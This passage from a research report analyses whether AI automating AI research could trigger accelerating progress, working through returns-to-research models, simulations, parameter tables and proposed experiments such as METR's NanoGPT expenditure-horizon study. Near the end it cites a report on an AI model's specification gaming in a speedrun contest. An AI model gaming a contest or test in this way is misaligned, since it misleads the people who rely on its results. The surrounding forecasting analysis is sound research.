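Only the unadjusted poll exceeds the lower threshold of 7%. METR's respondents mostly used models released before Opus 4.8, so their gains per point may be somewhat higher than the table indicates. Still, the reversal at r = 2.1 requires both a high estimate of r and an uplift figure that almost everyone who has examined it considers too high.

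### Easy improvements run out

An average over 16 points need not hold for the next one. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, give a reason to expect less. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, though slowly, while AI agents quickly pick the low ones and can't reach the rest. If h is the share of apples within the agents' reach, then:

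share remaining = h·e^(−k_H·x_H − k_A·x_A) + (1 − h)·e^(−k_H·x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are spending on people and agents, and k_H and k_A are the rates at which each finds apples within reach.

Suppose agents can reach 40% of the improvements and find them ten times as fast per dollar as people do, and that people find about 1% of the remaining improvements for every $10,000 spent. With a budget of $100,000, agents working alone find 25% of all improvements and people working alone find about 10%. At roughly $500,000, both find about 40%. With $1 million, people find 63%, while agents are still at 40%. Which group comes out ahead in a test therefore depends on how long the test runs.

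In this model, each new generation of agents brings a single jump in progress. Once the agents have made the easy improvements, people continue to make progress at the same proportional rate as before. A company that measured its research speed just after a release would see a large gain and might mistake it for a lasting one. The standard growth model can't represent this because it describes the state of technology with a single number, A, which doesn't show whether the remaining improvements are easy or hard.

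Agents' record on small training problems is consistent with this. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work on a small language model for two days. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut training time by around 11%. In a public contest to train a model to GPT-2's level as fast as possible, two improvements credited to AI systems saved about 1% each, while Muon, a training method that people invented, saved 21%. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment on the same problem in which an agent's progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. That result comes from a single run, and most of this evidence predates the strongest current models.

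The tree model can also produce an acceleration. If improvements make the next generation of agents more capable, that generation can reach improvements higher in the tree. Progress sustains itself if these newly reachable improvements extend the agents' reach by more than the previous step did, which depends on how many improvements lie just beyond their current reach. An acceleration could therefore start where improvements are close together and end where there is a gap. The model leaves out the help that agents give to people. Cunningham and Shetty note that frequent releases and new human discoveries would make progress look smoother than a series of jumps.

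### More tasks become automatable

The parameter can rise as AI takes over more kinds of work. Benjamin F. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives a formula for the machines' share of research spending, which again measures how strongly better machines speed up progress:

s = α / (α + (1 − α)·m^(1−σ))

where α is the share of tasks that machines do, m is their cost advantage over people on those tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

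If σ = 0.5 and AI does half the tasks at the same cost as people, its share of spending is 50%, and a 1% improvement in AI speeds up progress by 0.5%. If AI becomes 100 times as cost-effective at the same tasks, its share falls to 9% and further improvement adds little, because the laboratory spends most of its money on the tasks that only people can do. If AI can also do more of the tasks, 90% instead of half, and is still 100 times as cost-effective, its share rises to 47%.

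AI seems to be moving into tasks beyond coding. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Choosing between options is easier than deciding what to study, but it is part of research judgement.

Anthropic's code figures also suggest that the parameter has risen. Code output per contributor was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Kwa's square-root rule implies that researcher uplift rose from 1.6 to 2.8 in that half-year. If capability rose by about one ECI point a month throughout, each point added about 5% to researchers' output before the end of 2025 and about 10% afterwards. With a labour exponent of 0.55,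 each point therefore raised research effort by about 3% before the end of 2025 and 5% afterwards. The later figure is still below both thresholds, but another doubling would take it past the lower one. The true rise was smaller if code became less valuable per line over the same period, which it may have.

### Delays and the recursive reproduction number

The three-factor condition shows whether a loop would sustain an acceleration, but not how long each turn of the loop takes. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds this delay. He defines a recursive reproduction number, similar to the one that epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

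N = χ·a/s

Here a is the potential gain in research productivity from a small rise in AI capability, and χ is the fraction of that gain that survives review, testing and deployment. The hardness s (Burtsev's σ) is the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small gain grows from one development cycle to the next if N is above 1 and fades if N is below 1. If code review becomes a bottleneck, for example, χ falls, which lowers N.

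This condition is nearly the same as Cunningham and colleagues'. If we measure capability by the logarithm of efficiency, then s = β and χ·a = λ·ε(R,C)·ε(C,A). N is then r·ε(R,C)·ε(C,A), the left-hand side of their condition.

The delay τ keeps the growth rate of a gain below ln(N)/τ, however much staff and compute a laboratory has, but it doesn't change the threshold. Burtsev uses a delay of half a year in his main examples. With the favourable figures from the calibration, an r of 2.1 and a gain of 9% per point, N is about 1.18, and a small extra gain in capability would take at least two years to double. At N = 2, it could double in about six months. A loop that has only just passed the threshold could therefore look like ordinary progress for some time.

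A feedback loop below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. If the elasticities stay constant and outside inputs keep growing, feedback multiplies the long-run growth rate of efficiency by 1/(1 − N). At N = 0.56, the value in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, efficiency would eventually grow 2.3 times as fast as it would without feedback. At N = 0.2, which follows from Kwa's central estimate after the adjustment for labour's exponent, it would grow 1.3 times as fast. In Burtsev's simulations, feedback that never reaches the threshold shortens the time to AGI from 24 years to about 21, and the strongest feedback he considers shortens it to 4.5. He chose these strengths for illustration, because no direct estimates of them exist.

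Burtsev also considers several laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose each of two laboratories has a reproduction number N of 0.7 from its own work and gains 0.4 from the other's. Neither loop would sustain itself alone, but the combined N is 1.1. A calibration based on one company's uplift can therefore miss an acceleration across the field. The main version of his model caps capability, so N eventually falls below 1 unless a new research approach raises the cap.

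## How forecasts change with the parameter values

When the returns to research, r, are close to 1, a small change in r can turn a forecast of acceleration into one of slowdown. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, but how soon it becomes much faster also depends on λ, on how much automation raises the pace at the start, and on how much software can still improve. Results from several models that combine these quantities range from an almost even split between explosion and no explosion to a singularity within six years.

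### How quickly doubling times change

When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency takes a constant multiple of the time the previous one took. That multiple is:

2^(β−λ) = 2^(λ·(1/r − 1))

The sign of the exponent depends only on r. A small λ brings the multiple closer to 1, which weakens both accelerations and slowdowns.

The table assumes the first doubling after automation takes one month. At a steady pace, ten doublings (a gain of about a thousandfold) would take ten months.

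| r | λ | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Change in pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.19 | 25 months | Halves after 4 doublings |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.09 | 15 months | Halves after 8 |
| 1.07 | 1 | 0.96 | 8.2 months | Doubles after 15 |
| 1.07 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 9.0 months | Doubles after 31 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.89 | 6.3 months | Doubles after 6 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 7.8 months | Doubles after 12 |
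| 3 | 1 | 0.63 | 2.7 months | Doubles after 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 4.4 months | Doubles after 3 |

With λ = 1, raising r from 0.8 to 1.2 cuts the time for a thousandfold gain from about two years to about six months. Most published estimates of r for software have errors at least as large as that change in r. Raising r from 1.2 to 3 saves less than four more months, but it greatly affects growth after the tenth doubling.

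When r is just above 1, progress accelerates so slowly that anyone watching it for a year or two would probably describe it as steady exponential growth. At r = 1.07, efficiency has to rise about 40,000-fold before the pace of progress doubles, even with λ = 1. If efficiency initially doubled every nine months, the pace would take eight and a half years to double with λ = 1 and about 17 years with λ = 0.5.

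### Separate conditions for efficiency and capability

The value of 1.07 is Tadepalli's central estimate of the returns for inference efficiency. His model has a second condition, for capability, here the share of research tasks that AI can do. If a 1% rise in the level of AI technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%, the two returns are:

efficiency returns = λ·η/β

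capability returns = λ·μ/((1 − σ)·β)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which he takes to be below 1. A software intelligence explosion requires both returns to exceed 1, and the smaller one eventually determines the rate of acceleration. For example, with efficiency returns of 1.07, capability returns of 3 and of 30 lead to the same long-run acceleration.

In this model, the share of tasks done by humans shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Growth can still explode if that share shrinks fast enough. This is useful to forecasters, who can observe the speed of automation today but not full automation.

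The level of AI technology has no natural unit, so nobody can measure η or μ directly. But on a balanced growth path, each return equals a ratio of growth rates. For efficiency, it is the growth rate of inference efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For capability, Tadepalli needs to know how quickly AI is taking over research tasks. No one has published a list of those tasks showing which ones AI can do, so he infers the speed from METR's time horizon.

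He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. He also assumes that task lengths have a Pareto tail, meaning that beyond a certain length, the share of research hours in tasks longer than T falls in proportion to T^(−k). Each doubling of the horizon then leaves people with the same fraction of their previous work, about 40% with his central k of 1.31. If people still did half the work when the horizon was eight hours, they would do 20% of it at 16 hours and 8% at 32.

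The formula for capability returns becomes:

k · s · g_h / ((1 − σ) · g_R)

where g_h is the growth rate of the time horizon and s is the share of that growth that comes from better software rather than more training compute.

The last two columns below show how each return changes when one input moves to either end of Tadepalli's range and the others stay at their central values. Growth rates are continuous annual rates.

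| Input | Central value | Range | Efficiency returns | Capability returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of inference efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | 0.5 to 2.3 | No effect |
| Growth of research effort, g_R | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | 1.4 to 0.8 | 4.6 to 2.6 |
| Growth of time horizon, g_h | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | No effect | 2.8 to 4.2 |
| Software's share of horizon growth, s | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | No effect | 2.3 to 5.3 |
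| Tail index of task lengths, k | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | No effect | 1.4 to 4.9 |
| Substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | No effect | 1.3 to 7.9 |

No single input brings the capability returns below 1, so that condition looks fairly safe if the model is right. It takes two unfavourable values at once, such as k at 0.52 and σ at zero, which lower the returns to about 0.5.

The weakest capability input is probably k. Tadepalli fits it to 96 METR tasks with known human completion times, but his fit starts at four hours, and only 15 of the tasks took people longer than that. None took longer than 18.5 hours. If he starts the fit at one hour instead, k falls from 1.31 to 0.52, and each doubling of the horizon removes only 30% of the remaining work. Records of 246 issues from METR's first developer trial give a k of 1.87, but METR had asked those developers for short tasks. Neither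 dataset is a sample of AI research. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and a clear scope, which many research problems lack.

The efficiency condition is much closer to failing. Tadepalli's pooled rate of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight is on the 1.17 from the price study of open-weight models. The other three get a sixth each. They are training estimates of 0.99 for language models and 0.92 for computer vision, and an estimate of 0.09 that counts only the gains in the retraining experiments that don't depend on scale. Without the 0.09 estimate, the average would be 1.08 and the efficiency returns would be about 1.26. But that estimate arguably deserves more weight, because gains that appear only at larger scales may not arrive when compute is fixed. Used alone, it would put the returns at 0.1.

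### Why 49% of draws is not a probability

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of the six inputs from distributions over their ranges. The efficiency returns exceeded 1 in 56% of the draws and the capability returns in 85%. Both exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws, only the capability returns in 37%, only the efficiency returns in 7%, and neither in 7%.

The capability returns have a central estimate of 3.45 but a median of 2.01 across the draws, because the ranges for k and σ extend further below their central values than above them. The smaller of the two returns has a central estimate of 1.07 and a median of 0.99, so the model predicts an explosion at the central values but narrowly fails to at the median. He points out that this difference is not meaningful with data this uncertain.

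The 49% figure is the share of draws that satisfy both conditions, and it depends on distributions that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. He says it isn't the probability of an explosion. Even if one accepts the model, the data are too noisy to give a precise probability, and they come from a period in which people did most of the research.

The growth rate of research effort shows how much depends on those choices. His central value of 0.86 is based on staff alone. With experimental compute included, effort grew at about 1.15 a year, the upper end of his range. If that were the true value, the efficiency condition would hold in about 29% of draws, so at most 29% could produce an explosion. At the lower end, 0.64, the condition would hold in about 82%. He also mentions that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by about 23% a year, far below his range.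 Dividing by that rate would give efficiency returns of 4.4.

The model also leaves out experimental compute. If the number of experiments limits progress, both conditions could hold without an explosion.

### Which uncertainty matters most

To find out which inputs drive the result, Tadepalli scored each draw 1 if it was an explosion and 0 if it wasn't, then calculated how much of the variance in that score would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true value of one input. Learning the growth of inference efficiency would remove 45% of the variance, and learning the growth of research effort would remove 11%. The tail index and σ account for 2% each, software's share of horizon growth for 1%, and the growth of the time horizon for almost nothing.

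In the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, the growth rate is below about 0.66 a year. Research effort grows faster than that in nearly every draw, so the efficiency condition almost always fails. To the nearest per cent, 0% of these draws are explosions, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. The inputs that affect only the capability returns matter little because the condition on those returns usually holds whatever their values.

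Learning efficiency growth alone would remove 45% of the variance, and learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. The remaining 31% depends on combinations of inputs. For example, an efficiency growth rate of 0.9 is enough if research effort grows at 0.8 but not if it grows at 1. A perfect measurement of efficiency growth would therefore leave more than half of the uncertainty until someone also measured research effort.

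These percentages cover only the model's six inputs, so an input that the model omits gets a share of zero, however important it is. The elasticity of substitution between labour and experimental compute could determine whether an explosion is possible, but it isn't one of the six. The σ that accounts for 2% of the variance is a different elasticity, which measures substitution between research tasks.

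Tadepalli concludes from the same result that a regulator who wanted to slow AI progress should prioritize efficiency. At his central values, reducing the efficiency returns by about 6% would prevent an explosion, whereas the capability returns would have to fall by more than two thirds. But an error of 6% in either growth rate would have the same effect on the forecast as that 6% reduction, and the errors in both are several times larger.

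### How large a software explosion could be

Forecasts of how much progress an explosion would bring need a starting pace and an end point. In their 2025 paper for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after AI has taken over all AI research, with compute held constant. In the starting event, a company replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast, so cognitive labour rises 900-fold.

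The simulation draws four quantities at random:

| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to cognitive labour, r_cog | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at the recent rate | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of parallel labour, λ·α | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In the last row, α is the elasticity of research effort with respect to cognitive labour. The doubling-time formula is the same as before, with λ·α in place of λ and r_cog in place of r. At the medians, the second doubling takes 0.97 times as long as the first.

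Estimates of the initial speed-up rest mainly on people's judgement. Five AI researchers surveyed gave answers that imply about a tenfold speed-up in software progress when asked for the total, and 28-fold when asked about each source separately. A simple growth model gives 15-fold. In that model, 30 times as many researchers speed up software progress only 2.8-fold, because their work overlaps and they share a fixed amount of compute, while thinking 30 times as fast speeds it up 5.5-fold. Forethought chose a median of 8, lower than most of these estimates, because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easier improvements.

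All of this assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1. If it were 0.7, with equal weights on the two inputs, the fivefold ceiling on research effort would also cap the initial speed-up and rule out the upper half of the range.

Estimating the distance to the limits involves even more guesswork. Forethought uses human learning as a reference point, which it puts at roughly 10^24 operations over a lifetime, and assumes that the first AI able to automate research takes about 10^28 operations to train. Given the possible error in both figures, training could become 100 to a million times more efficient before it matched human learning. Better data and learning algorithms might then add another factor of 10^4 to 10^10, though Forethought calls this a massive uncertainty. Effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so the combined gain of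 10^6 to 10^16 corresponds to 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate.

As software approaches its limits, r_cog falls by a constant amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit. If it starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings. By then, progress is less than a third faster than it was just after the initial jump, and it begins to slow. If r_cog starts at 3.6, it stays above 1 for 72% of the doublings, and the pace rises by a factor of hundreds. The linear decline is an assumption, and Forethought acknowledges that returns could instead fall much sooner or hold up until just before the limit.

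The headline results are measured in years of overall AI progress at the recent rate. In 57% of simulation runs, at least three years of overall progress happen within one year, and in 18%, at least ten years do. Because the paper attributes half of recent progress to software and half to compute, three years of overall progress corresponds to six years of software progress.

The one-year figures would be almost the same if software progress jumped to its new pace and then stayed there, with no acceleration, slowdown or limit. Three years of overall progress in one year would then need an initial speed-up of at least 6, which has a 60% chance under Forethought's distribution. Ten years of progress would need a speed-up of at least 20, which has a 17% chance.

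| Overall progress | Period | Simulation | Constant pace after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The close match over one year is partly a coincidence. High returns push some runs over the threshold, while low returns and the limits keep others below it, and the two effects roughly cancel. They don't cancel over four months, because short, extreme bursts happen mostly in runs with high returns. The value of r_cog therefore matters much more for these bursts. For predicting whether a year brings three years' progress, however, better evidence about the initial speed-up would help at least as much as better evidence about returns.

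Two variants of the simulation support this reading. In one, laboratories must spend some of their software gains on shortening training runs as progress speeds up, which changes the results by only a percentage point or two. The other starts earlier, with AI assistance building up gradually over five years, and uses a median r_cog of 1.7 and a median distance to the limits of 14 factors of ten. The chance of three years' progress in one year rises only from 56% to 59%, but the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises from 17% to 32%. The tenfold case is sensitive to higher returns and more distant limits because it requires a sustained acceleration.

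Forethought also concludes that progress won't be 30 times faster over a whole year without a major change in how AI works. This follows almost directly from the inputs, because no run contains more than 16 years of progress in total. No run can therefore have 30 years of progress in one year, whatever the value of r_cog.

### Research judgement as a separate parameter

In most of these models, better AI is equivalent to more AI researchers. *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast by the AI Futures Project, gives more weight to research judgement, the skill of choosing what to work on and which experiments to run. Its method also relies less on r. According to Forethought, it mainly estimates how long humans would take to develop superhuman AI without AI assistance, then how much AI would shorten that time.

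Research judgement has a very large effect on the forecast. *AI 2027* estimates a fivefold speed-up from AI that matches the best human programmers but lags behind in research judgement, and a 417-fold speed-up from AI that also surpasses the best human researchers. A step that would take people alone ten years would take two years with the first speed-up and about nine days with the second.

Judgement might have such a large effect because better-chosen experiments don't need more compute. One way to represent this is to multiply research effort by a quality term that grows in proportion to A^m. If the number of experiments is fixed and extra labour no longer helps, growth still accelerates when:

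r · m > 1

If r is 1.2, the value of each experiment would have to rise by at least 78% when efficiency doubles. Nobody has measured m. Better selection can bring only a limited gain, so the condition could hold for a while and then fail.

Tadepalli counts superhuman judgement only as an efficiency gain on the task of choosing research directions, and he acknowledges that this leaves out an explosion driven by judgement. If the AI Futures Project is right about the importance of judgement, his capability and efficiency returns could both be below 1 and progress could still accelerate. Forethought includes judgement indirectly, through its adjustment for capability. Its rough calculation gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median scenario in *AI 2027*.

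### Feedback through the rest of the economy

Holding compute fixed leaves out the feedback loops through chips and investment, which the network model of Davidson and colleagues includes. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years, meaning that output in the model becomes infinite.

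A two-sector example shows how 5% can matter. Suppose that better software and better chips both increase the number of AI researchers a company can run, that AI does all software research, and that a 1% rise in the number of AI researchers adds a% to research effort on chips. If r_S and r_H are the returns to research in software and hardware, growth in the AI workforce feeds on itself when:

r_S + a · r_H > 1

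Software returns of 0.9 are too low to cause an explosion alone. Bloom and colleagues' data on transistor density imply returns of about 5 for chips, so with a at 5%, the sum is 0.9 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.15, and growth accelerates. A small amount of automation has a large effect because it applies to a technology with high returns. If the returns for chips are 2.5, the value based on the semiconductor industry's productivity, the sum is 1.025. If software returns are also lowered to 0.8, it falls to 0.925, below the threshold of 1.

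Davidson and colleagues' model adds the loop through research funding, so its result depends less on r for software than the results of fixed-compute models do, and more on how AI affects other kinds of research. Diminishing returns or bottlenecks can still prevent explosive growth. If the tasks that people still do are hard to replace, automating a fixed 5% of tasks loses its effect as AI labour becomes abundant, because the remaining 95% limits output. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if task automation advances fast enough.

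That proviso resembles the capability condition, since both depend on whether AI automates the remaining tasks fast enough. Tadepalli's estimates suggest that automation is going well in AI research. They provide little evidence about chip factories or medicine, where much of the work is physical and METR's time horizon doesn't measure it.

The six-year figure is also less certain than its precision suggests. Tadepalli notes that the calibration's growth rate for software researchers, 110% a year, is inferred from other assumptions rather than measured. Because no economy can produce infinite output, the date marks the point where the model stops describing a real economy.

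### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, models investment in more detail. It has three parts. The first turns investment into effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The second turns effective compute into automation. More compute for training raises the share of tasks AI can do, and more compute for running AI raises the number of digital workers available for each task. The third calculates economic output, part of which is reinvested in AI.

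*GATE* calculates how much is invested by assuming a planner who divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research to maximize people's consumption over time. In the model, expanding too quickly is costly, and users can add limits on hardware efficiency. In the default version, the planner knows in advance how much compute automation will require.

The default scenario forecasts that the world economy will grow 23% in 2027. An episode of an economics podcast, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, highlighted this figure, which one host in particular found hard to believe. Growth is so high largely because the planner immediately puts 20% of world output into AI, which Epoch AI itself describes as unrealistic. A planner who is certain of an enormous return has good reason to spend that much, but real investors don't have that certainty, and a company that pays for AI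 research doesn't receive all of its benefits.

Three optional settings address these problems. They make investors uncertain about how much compute automation needs, reduce spending on research whose benefits go to others, and keep displaced workers from moving to new tasks. Epoch AI reports that with all three switched on, the world economy still grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks. That matches the fastest growth East Asian economies achieved in the twentieth century.

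The output possible with 40% of tasks automated depends strongly on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Tadepalli took his value of 0.61 from *GATE*, which allows values from 0.17 to 0.83. His formula for the ceiling on research effort also applies to any workforce whose tasks combine in the same way. If AI supplies unlimited labour for 40% of tasks and displaced workers move to the other 60%, output could rise at most 3.7-fold at a σ of 0.61, 1.9-fold at 0.17 and 20-fold at 0.83. If displaced workers leave the labour force instead, the ceiling at 0.61 falls to 2.2-fold because fewer people do the remaining tasks.

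The other inputs that *GATE* treats as crucial are the returns to research on hardware and software, the cost of expanding quickly, the limits on hardware efficiency and the amount of compute that full automation requires. This compute requirement largely determines the timing, because in this model only effective compute makes AI more capable. Doubling the requirement delays full automation by the time the economy takes to double its effective compute. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, that delay would be less than four months, but a millionfold error in the requirement would move the date by six years.

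Some omissions make the model too optimistic and others too pessimistic. It assumes that AI can replace people at every task without extra equipment such as robots, and it leaves out shortages of training data. On the other hand, it omits progress in technologies unrelated to AI, which would add to growth. It also uses a fixed list of tasks, although new kinds of work could appear as old ones are automated.

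Epoch AI presents the outputs as conditional forecasts, not as its own predictions, and regards the general patterns as more reliable than the numbers. Some results may be artefacts, because the software that searches for the planner's best choice can fail for certain parameter values. When a result is surprising, the documentation recommends changing the parameters slightly and rerunning the model to see whether the result changes much.

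## Data and experiments that would narrow the ranges

AI companies hold records that could narrow the ranges for the growth rates of efficiency and research effort, the two inputs that matter most in Tadepalli's forecast. Those records are not much help in estimating λ or σ, because staff and compute have grown together. Estimating λ and σ takes experiments that vary staff and compute independently. AI agents now make such experiments affordable on small models, though the results may not apply to large ones.

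| Quantity | Observation that would identify it | Who could make it | Cost | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g_A | Compute used to train and run models since 2024, matched by performance | AI companies | Low if existing models are enough | Better data and larger training runs look like better algorithms |
| g_R | Yearly spending on staff, experiments and AI labour, with the price of each | AI companies | Low | A company's accounts leave out outside research |
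| λ | Progress of teams when labour and compute rise by the same factor | Anyone with AI agents and chips | Roughly $1 million or more | The result applies only to team sizes near those tested |
| σ | Progress of teams when only one input rises | Anyone with AI agents and chips | Same experiment as for λ | Compute may matter more for large models |
| β | Progress from the same effort at an earlier and a later stage of one project | A company with unpublished code | Moderate | Few projects improve enough to show a trend |
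| ε(R,C) | Progress of researchers who receive weaker or stronger models at random | Companies and outside evaluators | Mainly researchers' time | A set task leaves out the choice of what to study |
| ε(C,A) | Capability of models trained with old and new algorithms at several scales | AI companies | Very high near the frontier | Researchers design algorithms for the scale they expect |
| Share of research tasks AI can do | Records of how researchers spend their time | AI companies | Moderate | Company priorities change too |

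### Why Ho and Whitfill want experiments

Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue that researchers have already got most of the value out of existing data. They object partly to its quality, since neither paper counts nor one company's inputs capture all the research behind language models. But better records of the same kind still wouldn't show what happens when only labour grows, because no laboratory has ever multiplied its researchers a thousandfold while its compute stayed the same. Ten more years in which both inputs grow could give a more precise estimate of r, but only for that kind of growth.

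A first experiment could measure how much software progress comes from better data by training old and new algorithms on both old and new text. Suppose that, compared with the old algorithm on old text, the new algorithm on new text needs 27 times less compute and the old algorithm on new text needs 9 times less. Data then accounts for two thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale. A large share for data would make a software intelligence explosion less likely, unless AI can produce the better data itself.

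Ho and Whitfill also propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. The bottleneck argument would look weak if researchers with a tenth of the compute made nearly as many improvements, and strong if their discoveries fell almost tenfold. A related experiment would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they do, laboratories could save compute by experimenting on small models.

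Experiments are unlikely to settle the matter. Forecasters would still have to put the results into a growth model that may be wrong, and a test at frontier scale needs a training run that few organisations can afford.

### Records that companies could publish

Ho and Whitfill's pessimism about historical data applies mostly to public data. Cunningham and colleagues count efficiency growth inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns. They ask companies to publish the training compute of models released since 2024, for which outside estimates are uncertain.

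Even moderate errors in those estimates can change r substantially. Suppose a 2026 model matches a 2024 model with one ninth of the training compute, so efficiency has tripled each year. An outsider who overestimates the newer model's compute by a factor of two will calculate a gain of 2.1 times a year, and one who underestimates it by the same factor will calculate 4.2 times. If research effort also tripled each year, they would estimate r at 0.68 and 1.3 respectively, instead of 1. Companies would need to report post-training compute as well, because they have published little about how performance grows with compute in reinforcement learning.

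To measure research effort, Cunningham and colleagues want data on spending over time on staff, experiments and AI labour, with researchers separated from engineers and senior staff from junior. They also suggest that companies publish their total research spending and their own index of input prices. If a company divides its budget badly, its spending shares won't equal the true elasticities, but they will still reflect what the company believes each input contributes.

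In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics for the automation of AI research, many of them about human oversight. Three would help measure research effort: the number of researchers, the division of compute between activities, and compute's share of research spending. Chan and colleagues consider all three relatively straightforward to track. They also suggest software that classifies researchers' on-screen activity. It could show people moving from writing code to checking AI's work, but it would raise privacy concerns.

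None of these metrics measures automation cleanly. For example, Chan and colleagues expect that headcount might stay high or even rise before full automation, because AI makes the remaining human work more valuable. A company that looked only for a fall in research staff could therefore miss most of the automation.

Companies have started to release such data. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic has reported on contributor productivity and AI's role in development, while OpenAI has reported the pace of experiments and how often agents need human intervention on tasks of different lengths. OpenAI cautions that its figures for code and experiments are easy to measure but hard to interpret, because the tasks that AI automates least will take up more of researchers' effort and limit progress.

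### Efficiency at several scales

Training compute alone can't show how much of an efficiency gain would remain if compute stopped growing, so Cunningham and colleagues ask for efficiency estimates at several scales. A company could train an older and a newer algorithm with budgets of 10^20, 10^22 and 10^24 operations. If the newer one reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every budget, its advantage doesn't depend on scale. If the factor is 2 at the smallest budget and 8 at the largest, much of the gain came from larger training runs. The largest runs would account for 99% of the compute, so leaving them out would make the study far cheaper but much less informative about frontier models.

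Even a perfect study of past algorithms might be a poor guide to progress if compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found algorithms that favour large scales because they expected compute to keep growing. Without that expectation, they might look for different ones.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to GPT-2's level on fixed hardware, contributors have cut training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. So algorithms can improve a great deal at one small scale. However, METR (2026) found that most early records imported or adapted known techniques, so much of the contest's progress came from research elsewhere.

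### What agents achieved on NanoGPT

METR used the same contest in July 2026 to try out a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers make equal progress on a problem. The agent makes more progress than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

To estimate the human effort involved, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their improvements. Those improvements took about 140 hours of work and made training 9.8% faster in total. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind each contribution, then raised those estimates by 58% because they were lower than what the contributors reported. The two methods gave 14 and 16 hours per 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

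Six AI models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026. A run lasted up to five days and cost up to about $10,000, most of it for experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when retested. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5%, whereas $10,000 of human labour should have produced a speed-up of about 4%. The contest's maintainer judged that the changes responsible for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's gain were good enough to adopt.

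The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress. If people need only $1,000 for each 1%, Opus 4.8's horizon falls from $3,300 to $120, and if they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400. The improvement between older and newer models is more reliable than any single horizon. The measure also leaves out people working with agents, and it becomes undefined once agents keep up with people at large budgets.

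Taken at face value, METR's human data also imply a β near zero and an r far above 1, because the labour needed for each 1% gain in efficiency stayed about the same while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. But the data cover only one doubling of efficiency, and the record of hours is rough. If the labour needed for each 1% gain actually rose by 40% over that period, β would be about 0.5, and r would be 2 with λ = 1. METR doubts that the labour needed would stay this stable over a wider range.

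The agent results may already be out of date. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that in a similar contest for image classifiers, Anthropic's newer model Fable introduced new ideas, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted existing settings.

### A worked design with compute and AI labour

Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating σ by giving teams random amounts of labour and compute. This would be expensive with people, so they propose using AI labour instead. A company can double an AI team by running more copies of the same system, so the new copies are exactly as able as the old ones.

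Suppose every team starts with the same training program and has a week to make it more efficient. The teams are split into four groups. One gets standard amounts of experimental compute and AI labour, and the others get twice the compute, twice the labour, or twice as much of both. Let G(e,l) be the average proportional efficiency gain of teams with e times the standard compute and l times the standard labour. If the gains are small, the program becomes only slightly more difficult to improve during the week, so G is proportional to R^λ.

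Doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever the value of σ, which gives λ directly:

λ = log₂[G(2,2) / G(1,1)]

For σ, compare two products:

G(2,1) · G(1,2) and G(1,1) · G(2,2)

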